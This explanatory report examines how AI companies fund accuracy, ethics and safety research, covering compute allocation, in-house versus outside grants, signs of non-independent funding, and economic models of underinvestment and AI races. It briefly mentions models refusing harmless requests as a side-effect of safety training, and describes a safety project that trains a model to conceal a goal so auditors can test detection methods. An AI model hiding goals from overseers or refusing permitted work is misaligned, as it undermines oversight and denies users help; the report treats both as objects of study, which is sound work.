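# Company funding of research on AI accuracy and ethics, and how to judge whether it is enough

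## What this research is and what it competes with inside an AI company

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems fund research to make the systems more powerful, to make their answers more accurate, and to reduce the harm they do to users and to people who don't use them. All of this research draws on the same budgets and mostly runs on the same machines, so more of one kind usually means less of another, or less computing power for paying customers.

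Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code after training on very large amounts of data. The model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning, the company gives the model tasks, scores its answers and adjusts it towards the answers that score well. Frontier companies are those whose models are among the most capable in the world. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers the five largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

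### Four kinds of research

Accuracy research tries to make a system's answers correct and its stated confidence match how often it is right. About nine in ten of the answers that a model gives with 90% certainty should be true. A typical project teaches a model to say when it does not know. Researchers collect questions that the model gets wrong, then change the scoring in training so that admitting ignorance scores higher than a confident guess. They are trying to eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations are common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, gives hallucination rates from 22% to 94% for 26 leading models on one new test. Accuracy can also depend on how a user phrases things. The same survey reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.2% to 64.4%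 when a test presented a false statement as something the user believed.

Ethics research is work on a system's effects on people and society, such as bias, privacy and misuse. Papers and companies often call it "responsible AI", a looser label. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses the label for the study of AI's ethical and societal implications, including whether AI is suitable for a given setting at all. Stanford HAI also includes factual accuracy and safety. For example, researchers studying a tool that ranks job applicants can give it pairs of applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's sex or ethnic group, and compare the scores. They can also compare rejection and error rates across groups of real applicants. Closing a gap is often harder than finding it, because the possible fixes can conflict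 with one another.

Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by making them follow their developers' intentions. Anthropic has one team that studies how language models work internally and another that examines what its newest models could mean for cybersecurity and biosecurity. A third, the Alignment team, works on keeping future models "helpful, honest, and harmless". In one kind of project, researchers train a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, and colleagues who do not know the goal try to discover it from the model's behaviour and internal workings. If they miss the planted goal, they have little reason to trust the same methods to find one that arose by accident.

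Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more, or work faster or more cheaply. Training a stronger model is the obvious example, but the final training run is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing power on research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research.

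### Where the kinds overlap

Those definitions sort research by its aim, but one piece of work can have two aims. Training on human ratings is the standard example. People pick the better of two answers from a model. The company trains a second model to predict their choices, then uses its predictions to score the first model's answers during reinforcement learning. Raters tend to prefer answers that do what the user asked, and they mark down insults and dangerous instructions, so the same procedure made models both safer and much more useful. It also helped turn raw text predictors into products that people would pay for. Models still learn to be safe and useful in the same stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems, writing code, and being honest and harmless among the things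 that models learn in reinforcement learning.

Fewer errors also make a better product. A lawyer who has to check every citation by hand gains little from a fast assistant, and will pay more for one that invents fewer cases. Anthropic makes a similar claim about its safety and interpretability research in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), where it says the research has both public benefit and "for-profit value" and gives this as its reason for doing the work in-house.

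The aims can also conflict. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training that improved safety reduced accuracy, and training that improved privacy reduced fairness. This can happen with refusals, since a model that declines more requests will help with fewer dangerous ones and probably with fewer harmless ones too.

Because safety and capability work overlap, spending on the same project can be counted as either. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and would rather misclassify safety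 work as capability work than the reverse. That makes sense for a limit that companies might try to evade by relabelling projects. It suits accuracy research badly, since most of that work improves the product and would be counted as capability work. A company that wants to show a large safety effort could instead count all its training on human ratings as safety work. Readers can compare two companies' figures only if they know how each classified the work that serves both purposes.

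### What a research team needs

A team needs staff, compute and access to models the company has not yet released. Compute is the processing power used to train, study and run AI systems, and companies measure it in chip-hours or money.

The staff are specialists whom capability teams also want. A researcher who can work out why a model invents sources could often make it better at programming instead. Ahmed and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go into industry, so companies hold much of the available talent. Some projects need skilled people more than chips. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, Anthropic has cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute does not directly show the total effort.

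Compute still limits what a team can find. Some faults may be noticeable only in large models; Ahmed and colleagues give toxic language as an example. A team that has only enough compute to experiment on small models could miss these faults, and university researchers often cannot reproduce large models.

Access to new models is the need least visible in a budget, because a team can have plenty of people and chips and still have only last year's model to study. Anthropic has argued that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, and that research on AI's effects on security, the economy and society does too. Researchers also need access before release. If they first see a model on release day, they can still describe its faults, but customers are already using it and a fix means changing a live product.

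### Three uses for the same chips

The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a frontier company's compute among three uses. It serves customers, which means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. It goes into capability research. And it goes into safety research. If *i*, *x* and *s* are the shares of the three, then

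*x* + *s* + *i* = 1,

and a chip-hour in one use is a chip-hour missing from the others. Accuracy and ethics research have no letter of their own in this equation. They fall under *s* or *x* according to how the company classifies shared work.

Even a rich company mostly cannot solve the problem within a year or two by renting more chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and cites the company's statements that demand has historically exceeded available capacity and that it commits to most of its compute years ahead. The shortage appears to be industry-wide. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page gives a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

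Some of this compute can't be moved freely between uses. Epoch AI points out that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and that the developers may not be able to move that compute into research. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory depend on what their parent companies allot them, and those companies also need chips for other businesses, such as recommending advertisements.

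Extra compute for safety research therefore has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now and the company's revenue, but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research leaves customers' service unchanged for now but delays better models. Gan's illustrative scenario assumes that 50% of compute initially goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of research compute in one week. The assumed 5% is not unreasonable by comparison, though research compute is only part of all compute.

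Moving five percentage points of compute from capability to safety would double safety compute and cut capability compute by a tenth. Capability research would slow by only about 5% at first, because Gan assumes that the pace of progress follows the square root of compute. Safety learning would speed up by only about a fifth, because half of it in the scenario needs no dedicated compute (the company learns by watching models already in use, for instance) and the other half has diminishing returns. Different assumptions would change the estimates for both slowdown and learning, but because safety starts with a much smaller share, a small cut to capability compute would still be a large increase in safety compute.

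### Work that is easily confused with research

Much of what a company does to protect users is not research, because it applies known methods to a particular product. Before a launch, staff check the model against accuracy targets set earlier. After the launch, content moderation uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to scan conversations for signs of misuse. Compliance staff make sure that the company meets its legal duties and can document that it does. Research, by contrast, produces a new finding or method that should carry over to the next product, such as a better misuse classifier.

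Companies sometimes report moderation and research as one total, which can be much larger than research alone. Dean and Larsen list misuse classifiers separately from research. In their hypothetical company, classifiers take 4% of compute and research with minimal effects on capabilities takes another 4%, so merging the two could double the reported figure. Moderation also grows with the number of customers, so a total that includes it will tend to rise with sales even if the research team hires no one.

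It is not always easy to tell from outside which work is research. Anthropic lists updates to its usage policy, improvements to its detection methods and payments to outsiders who find security flaws under one heading, post-deployment monitoring. Of these, only the work on detection methods might contain research. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies how the company's models affect people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, partly by interviewing users. This is clearly ethics research, but the team also uses the results to develop new tests and product changes, so its budget would mix research with ordinary development. Spending on moderation has to be subtracted from the total to find how much a company spends on research, even though moderation may well prevent more harm this month than any study will.

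### What "adequate" can mean

Whether a company funds enough research can be judged by its own interest, the public's interest, or a promise it has made. For its own interest, funding is enough when another dollar of research would no longer bring back a dollar in sales, avoided lawsuits or reputation. Judging by the public's interest also means counting gains and losses to everyone else. If the company made a promise, enough is whatever level it named, which may be wise or arbitrary.

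If the hiring tool wrongly rejects good applicants from one ethnic group, the employer who bought it may never learn whom it missed. The applicants are not the seller's customers, so the seller could lose very little. Spending almost nothing on tests for bias might then be enough to protect the seller's interests but far too little to protect the applicants.

Some companies have a legal duty to weigh both sides. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not specify how much to spend on research, so a stockholder and a rejected job applicant could reasonably disagree about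 the same budget.

How much a company has promised depends on the wording. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. The pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, so its share of OpenAI's total would fall as the company added more. This puts it further than the 20% figure suggests from the more demanding public-interest proposals, such as the call by Bengio and colleagues, which Gan cites, for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If "secured" meant the capacity in use at the end of 2023, a fifth of it was 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI was running two years later. Counting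 chips still on order in 2023 would raise that figure.

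## Deciding who should pay for the research

Governments and charitable foundations could pay for accuracy, ethics and safety research in place of AI companies, and some already do. People who think companies should pay give five main reasons. Some of these only support charging companies for research that outsiders do, while the rest support having the companies' own staff do it.

### The case for company money

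One reason companies should pay is fairness, because whoever creates a risk should pay to understand it. If the seller of a hiring tool doesn't pay to look for mistakes that harm rejected applicants, either taxpayers will or nobody will look. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, make a similar argument about FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They describe sponsorship as a "tax" on the organisations that may contribute most to the problems the conference studies, and they would prefer a real tax that independent public bodies spend. That preference makes sense, because fairness requires companies to pay for the research but gives them no right to decide how the money is spent.

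Companies also have things that outsiders lack: unreleased models, records of how people use the released ones, and a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that frontier laboratories are uniquely placed to do work that needs such models and compute. This is true today, but partly because companies keep their systems secret. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) argues that legislation could force them to give unaffiliated academics access. Anyone with enough money can rent compute, and a company could let outsiders test an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. Usage records are harder to share because they contain private conversations, so the case for in-house research is strongest for studies that depend on them.

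Faults that appear only in large models, such as the toxic language that Ahmed and colleagues mention, only partly support the case for in-house research. Outsiders can often find these faults in a finished model by paying for access, but they usually can't train several large models in slightly different ways to learn what caused them. A lot of useful research needs no large model at all. OpenAI concedes that companies have no advantage in many kinds of inquiry, and the outside projects it helps to fund include work in economics and computational complexity theory.

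A better reason to keep at least some researchers in-house is that a company needs them to understand what everyone else finds. Management scholars call the ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". If a university group publishes a new test for bias, somebody at the company has to notice it, judge whether it is any good and adapt it to the next model. A person who does similar research will probably manage this better than a product manager. Ahmed and colleagues cite evidence that firms have to take an active part in conferences to learn effectively from other researchers. A fairly small team might be enough, but it is useful only if it can change the product.

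The remaining reason is that when a company publishes why it chose one fix for bias over another, academics and non-profits can object. But this works only if the company also publishes results that embarrass it. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and, on certain subjects, to consult its policy and public relations teams. Anyone who relied on papers written under those instructions could judge the company's choices too favorably.

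### The objection that money steers the field

Critics reply that company money draws researchers towards questions that suit the company and improves its reputation. Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies, whose methods became public through litigation. In 1954 tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in over 400 newspapers that called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration". They also set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council boasted that it had given more than $130 million to independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers.

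Much of that research was good, and jurors in a 1990 trial saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. But lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. Most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health, and some went to studying other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. A funder can therefore distort a field through its choice of projects, even if no results are falsified.

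Abdalla and Abdalla looked at computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could determine the funding of 33 who had published on AI ethics, and 19 of these (58%) had at some point received money from a large technology company. The share among all AI professors was also 58% (48 of 83), so there is no sign that companies singled out ethicists. Another 16 ethics professors had disclosed too little about their funding to be classified. If none of them had received company money, the share among ethics professors would be 39%.

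The study also did not compare the findings of funded and unfunded researchers. A clean comparison would be hard because 32 of the 33 researchers had some financial tie to a large technology company once Abdalla and Abdalla included student funding and past jobs. They say they cannot prove that the companies intended to influence academia, but argue that the incentives would distort research even without that intention.

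Medicine has studies comparing company-sponsored research with other research, which AI lacks. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) summarises reviews of clinical trials, which found that company sponsorship is associated with results that favour the sponsor. Sponsored trials can be rigorous, and the bias comes from choices such as which results to publish and how to interpret them. It is reasonable to expect something similar in AI, though the size of the effect could be quite different because much ethics research doesn't test a single product against a clear outcome.

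Their evidence about AI itself comes mostly from one paper, presented at the 2021 FAccT conference. Pymetrics, which sold software for screening job applicants, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the software. The company set the audit's scope, and four of the paper's eight authors worked at Pymetrics, including the chief executive. The auditors checked whether the software selected each group of applicants at no less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, a threshold from US employment guidelines. The software passed, and Pymetrics then advertised it as "independently audited". Software can pass this test and still reject good applicants for reasons unrelated to the job, so the advertisement implied much more than the auditors had checked.

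The paper disclosed the funding and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues accept that an audit on other terms might have reached the same conclusion, but doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed the audit. That seems right to me, but one case doesn't show how common such arrangements are, and surveys don't either. When Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, surveyed people involved in the conference, one wrote that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research". This is evidence that researchers worry about company influence, but it doesn't measure that influence.

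In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept, Ochigame (2019) makes a different charge, that ethics research serves as lobbying. Ochigame, who worked for 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, argues that companies can accept voluntary principles or mild rules that require technical fixes, but oppose bans. Research on making a controversial technology fairer helps them argue that a ban is unnecessary.

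The main example is a 2018 California bill that expanded the use of software to score defendants before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use such software to decide whom to jail. The Partnership on AI, which five technology companies founded, drafted a statement on the minimum requirements for using the software responsibly. Joichi Ito, who directed the Media Lab, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say".

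This is first-hand evidence that an industry body preferred a milder conclusion than some of its academic members did. The evidence of a link to profit is weaker, because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial software, and the final statement mentioned that many experts think a score alone can never justify detention. Most of the money in the fund that Ito's group drew on came from two technology investors rather than from companies. Ochigame also claims that most well-funded work on ethical AI fits the industry's agenda, but gives no count and acknowledges that some of the work is useful.

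Nobody in this debate has measured how much company money has changed the findings of AI ethics research. The cases show how it could happen, and in most of them the funder controls the topic, scope or wording of the research.

### Separating money from control

If control is the main problem, a company could pay and leave the decisions to others. FAccT already works largely this way. Sponsors pay into a general fund, cannot specify how the conference spends it, and have no say over papers, speakers or prizes. Barocas and Hildebrandt also wanted the conference to publish what each sponsor gives, bar committee members from voting on sponsors that employ or fund them, and limit each sponsor to 20% of the sponsorship money. Barocas, who works at Microsoft Research, acknowledged a conflict of interest.

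Such rules stop a sponsor from giving orders, but the organisers may still worry about next year's money. In 2022 sponsors gave FAccT $365,000, nearly half of its costs, and 71% of that came from companies. Registration fees brought in $187,000, but essentials such as the venue cost $386,500, so without sponsors or other outside money the conference would have been almost $200,000 short. Barocas and Hildebrandt therefore wanted fees to cover the essentials. The organisers still turned down Google and Meta that year, though they accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company.

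Abdalla and Abdalla would rather end or severely curtail the financial ties, because they don't think disclosing and managing them is enough. Doing so could greatly hinder critical work, which they also say is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems.

Foundations are an alternative, but they are less separate from the industry than they look. Barocas and Hildebrandt point out that many of them spend fortunes made in industry and invest their endowments in the same companies that a conference might want to avoid. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the next wave of philanthropic money for AI safety depends on AI companies listing their shares. Donors whose wealth depends on those shares may never interfere with a grant, but they stand to lose money if a finding hurts the companies.

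### Four ways to pay

A company can fund its own research team, award grants directly, contribute to a pooled fund that somebody else runs, or pay a levy (a compulsory charge on the industry) that funds a public institute.

| | Access to models | Independence | Speed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Best, including unreleased models and usage records | Lowest, since managers can end a project or block a paper | Fastest, with no application round | Potentially the largest, because the company has the staff and chips |
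| Direct grant | Whatever the company agrees to | Depends on the contract; the company often picks the topic | Fairly fast | Varies widely, from about $1 million to $200 million in 2026 |
| Pooled fund run by others | Often released models only | Better, though funders can stop paying | Slow, often half a year or more | Tens of millions at most so far |
| Public institute with a levy | Depends on law or agreement | Highest with respect to companies, though governments have interests too | Slow to set up, then potentially fast | Whatever legislators decide |

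An in-house team is the natural choice for studying a model during development, since a round of grant applications could take longer than the development itself. For deciding whether a product on sale harms people, an outside group is worth the delay, because the company has the most to lose from the answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, is the closest existing example of the public institute in the table. It has priority access to leading models, so public researchers can study them, but it isn't funded by a levy.

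### Recent funds and grants

The AI Safety Fund shows how a pooled fund can lose some of its independence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropic donors in October 2023, and it has a little over $10 million. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. At first a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, in 2024 the fund would pay only for research on deployed models, so it would not fund work to find faults before release.

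The fund asked for further proposals in late 2024. About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that had received a total of more than $5 million. By then Meridian was winding down and the Forum was managing the fund directly. This means an association of AI companies now manages money meant for independent research on their models, though there is no sign that it has interfered with a grant. The fund is also tiny, equal to about 0.2% of the $5 billion of compute that OpenAI alone used for research and development in 2024, on Epoch AI's estimate.

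The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, is larger and keeps companies further from the choice of projects. Its funding totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. Amazon is contributing up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also backs the project. More than 800 groups applied, and the institute shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received money, about £450,000 each on average.

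OpenAI says that its grant does not influence the selection process, but the published rules would have allowed some influence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes an independent panel, but also says that each funder may score applications by its own criteria and that funders other than the government may set different terms. OpenAI's share of the total was about 21%, slightly above the limit that Barocas and Hildebrandt proposed for a single conference sponsor.

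The project's weakness is that its funding may not continue. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. But the institute's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. A professor can't easily take on a doctoral student for four years with money that may come only once.

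Companies have also given money and credits directly to outside researchers in 2026. Anthropic provided the University of Toronto with $1 million in credits for its Claude models. *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits*, from the university's Data Sciences Institute, says the institute will distribute them through its own competition, so the university chooses the projects. But the credits pay for Anthropic's models, not salaries, and are meant to help researchers use AI in their work, so it would be a mistake to count the whole $1 million as funding for accuracy or ethics research.

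Credits can make a company's contribution look larger than it is, because they cost the company only the compute used to provide them. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the British government is putting £100 million into the lab, while OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash.

Some grants pay outsiders to do work that starts from the company's own ideas. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced grants to 14 projects led by independent organisations. The grants are part of a commitment to help others test, challenge and build on policy ideas that OpenAI published in April. Anthropic has a $200 million fund for outside research on AI's economic effects, which covers policies the company proposed as well as other open questions. This fund is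 many times the size of either pooled fund. Researchers may well conclude that the companies' ideas are bad, but ideas the companies never had could get less attention.

A company can also keep full control of a large commitment. In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund for public benefit. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is itself a company, and the fund's purposes go well beyond research, so the size of the commitment is weak evidence of how much independent research the fund will support.

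### Signs that a grant is not independent

Anyone judging a grant should ask to see the contract. The clearest bad sign is a clause that lets the funder veto publication. A short, fixed delay is reasonable if the company needs time to fix a security flaw, but a company with an open-ended right of approval can hold back results it dislikes. Confidentiality agreements can have much the same effect. Young and colleagues note that researchers often sign them to get access to a firm and then face limits on what they can report. OpenAI's $2 million pledge for a research network on AI and children has better terms. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), the teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings.

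A funder can also shape the result before the work starts, as Pymetrics did by setting the scope of its audit. Readers can ask which likely failures the study leaves out and who made that decision. If the funder's employees are among the authors, nobody should call the study independent, even if it is honest.

The payment schedule matters too. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. This is sensible when a public body is checking that the work gets done, but a company with the same power could stop paying when early results look bad. It could also withdraw access to its models. Even a perfect contract doesn't protect a laboratory that gets most of its income from one company, because the company can decline to renew it.

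Readers should be suspicious when company-funded research keeps producing results that favour the company. Young and colleagues cite two studies of medical society meetings that found every industry-sponsored contribution favoured its sponsor.

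## Working out what a company has reason to fund on its own

AI companies fund some accuracy, ethics and safety research without outside pressure because it earns them money or saves them trouble. Anyone judging a research budget needs to know which projects those are, because pressure is only useful for the others, which bring the company little gain and may never start without it.

### Why firms spend too little on research

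In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson explained why private firms would spend less on basic research than is best for society. A firm funds a project if it expects to earn more than it spends. The project is worth funding for society if its benefits to everyone exceed its cost. The difference between the two tests is the spillover, the benefit or harm that the firm's choice causes for others.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect too little research in a market economy. Research is risky, and firms can't fully insure against failure because insurance would weaken their motive to succeed. A firm can capture only part of the value of what it finds. A finding costs the same to produce whether it is used in one product or a thousand, so the best price for society to charge for reusing it is close to zero, which would leave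 the finder with almost no revenue. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results mostly feed into other research.

AI companies could copy each other's research. Suppose a company spends two years training a model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Its rivals can see from the product that this is possible, read any paper about it, and hire the people who did it. Patents help only a little because, as Arrow pointed out, using information productively reveals at least part of it. Selling the method is also awkward, because a buyer can't tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay.

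Copying alone can't explain a shortage of ethics or safety research, because rivals can also copy capability research, and AI companies spend billions on that. A company with a stronger model can charge for it until its rivals catch up, and a few months of that may be enough to make the research profitable. A fix for a biased hiring tool mostly benefits job applicants, who aren't the seller's customers, so the seller could earn little from it even if rivals never copied the method.

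In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of the 1959 argument but no longer thought that basic research usually ignores practical uses. Much of it starts from a practical problem, and computer science is one of his examples. Companies may therefore have more reason to fund basic AI research than the original theory implied. A company might well pay for fairly basic work on how models function internally if it hopes to debug them faster. Nelson also came to think that economists were wrong to treat research as a gamble with known odds, because often nobody has imagined the path that the work eventually takes. A manager who demands a forecast return from every project will therefore probably reject some good ones.

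### Two rivals and a programme that neither funds

A small example shows how copying and outside benefits combine. Two rival companies can each run a research programme that costs $3 million. A programme saves the company that funds it $2 million, perhaps in complaints and lost customers. It saves the rival another $2 million, because the rival copies the fix, and it spares the public $6 million of harm. The companies' gains and losses, in millions of dollars, are:

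| | B funds | B does not fund |
|---|---|---|
| A funds | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| A does not fund | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Both get 0 |

If both fund, each saves 2 from its own programme and 2 from its rival's, pays 3, and ends up 1 ahead. But if B funds, A gets 2 by doing nothing and only 1 by funding. If B doesn't fund, A gets 0 by doing nothing and loses 1 by funding. Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it doesn't fund, and the same is true for B. So neither funds, even though each programme would bring benefits of 10 for a cost of 3.

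The companies could solve this by signing a contract to fund both programmes. If the two programmes would find much the same thing, the companies could run just one together, paying $1.5 million each, for a net gain of $500,000 each. They might also cooperate without a contract if they decide every year and can see each other's spending. Suppose each company funds its programme until its rival stops, and then stops for good. Continuing brings a company $1 million a year, while stopping brings $2 million once and nothing afterwards, so a company gains more by continuing if it values next year's dollar at more than 50 cents.

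None of these arrangements takes account of the public's $6 million. The companies would make the same decisions if it were $600 million. If a programme cost $5 million instead of $3 million, each company would lose $1 million when both funded one, so they would have no reason to sign a contract, even though each programme would still bring benefits worth twice its cost. Agreements between companies can deal with copying, but someone else has to represent the interests of people outside the agreement.

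### When the rivals are also racing

Research can delay a company as well as cost it money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

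A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when µ is larger. If µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by cutting precautions.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut brings it ε*se*/µ. The cut also costs it ε/*n*, because the team might have won anyway and is now more likely to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

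*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if µ is at least *en*.

If the teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the most capable team always wins. With full knowledge, its precautions depend on its lead over the runner-up. It chooses *s* = ∆/*e*, where ∆ is the lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is only just ahead takes few precautions. Setting µ = 1 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster:

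| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility raises the risk in every case. Adding teams usually raises it too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

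The surprising result is that the risk is lowest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals, but later work complicates this. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites research in which a team that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability, and other research in which a team that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk. Companies would also find it hard to remain ignorant of each other's progress, because the industry keeps releasing products and test scores.

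People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They reacted to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game risk much less than a board of directors, but the finding is a reason to look closely at the safety budget of a company that has recently lost its lead.

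### Getting rivals to cooperate

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skimping on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and few laws then dealt specifically with AI. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many harms fall on third parties, and regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology.

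"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five things that make cooperation more likely. A company should be more willing to invest in safety if it trusts its rivals to do the same, if everyone gains a lot from cooperating, if it loses little by being the only one to invest, if it gains little by holding back while the others invest, and if everyone loses a lot when nobody cooperates.

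Under their condition, trust alone does not make funding worthwhile in the two-firm example. Let *p* be the probability that the rival funds its programme. Funding is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1), or 2*p* − 1, and free-riding is worth 2*p*. Free-riding is therefore worth 1 more, however much the companies trust each other. Now suppose that customers leave a company that they catch free-riding, so that its gain falls from 2 to 0.5. Funding is then the better choice if *p* is above two-thirds, and a company could persuade its rival to fund by showing it what it spends.

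Industries have had mixed results regulating themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Most observers consider the inspections more successful. One likely reason is the institute's agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

### What newer models add

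In 2026, economists published models of AI races that cover budgets and timing in more detail than earlier ones. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

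When enough firms are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win (Dziuda, Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). This could be why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it, since a rule that slows every company would serve their own interests.

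In the model, giving each firm more money makes AGI arrive sooner. The extra money can increase safety when there are few firms, but it increases the danger when there are many. A company's growing wealth is therefore weak evidence that its safety work will improve.

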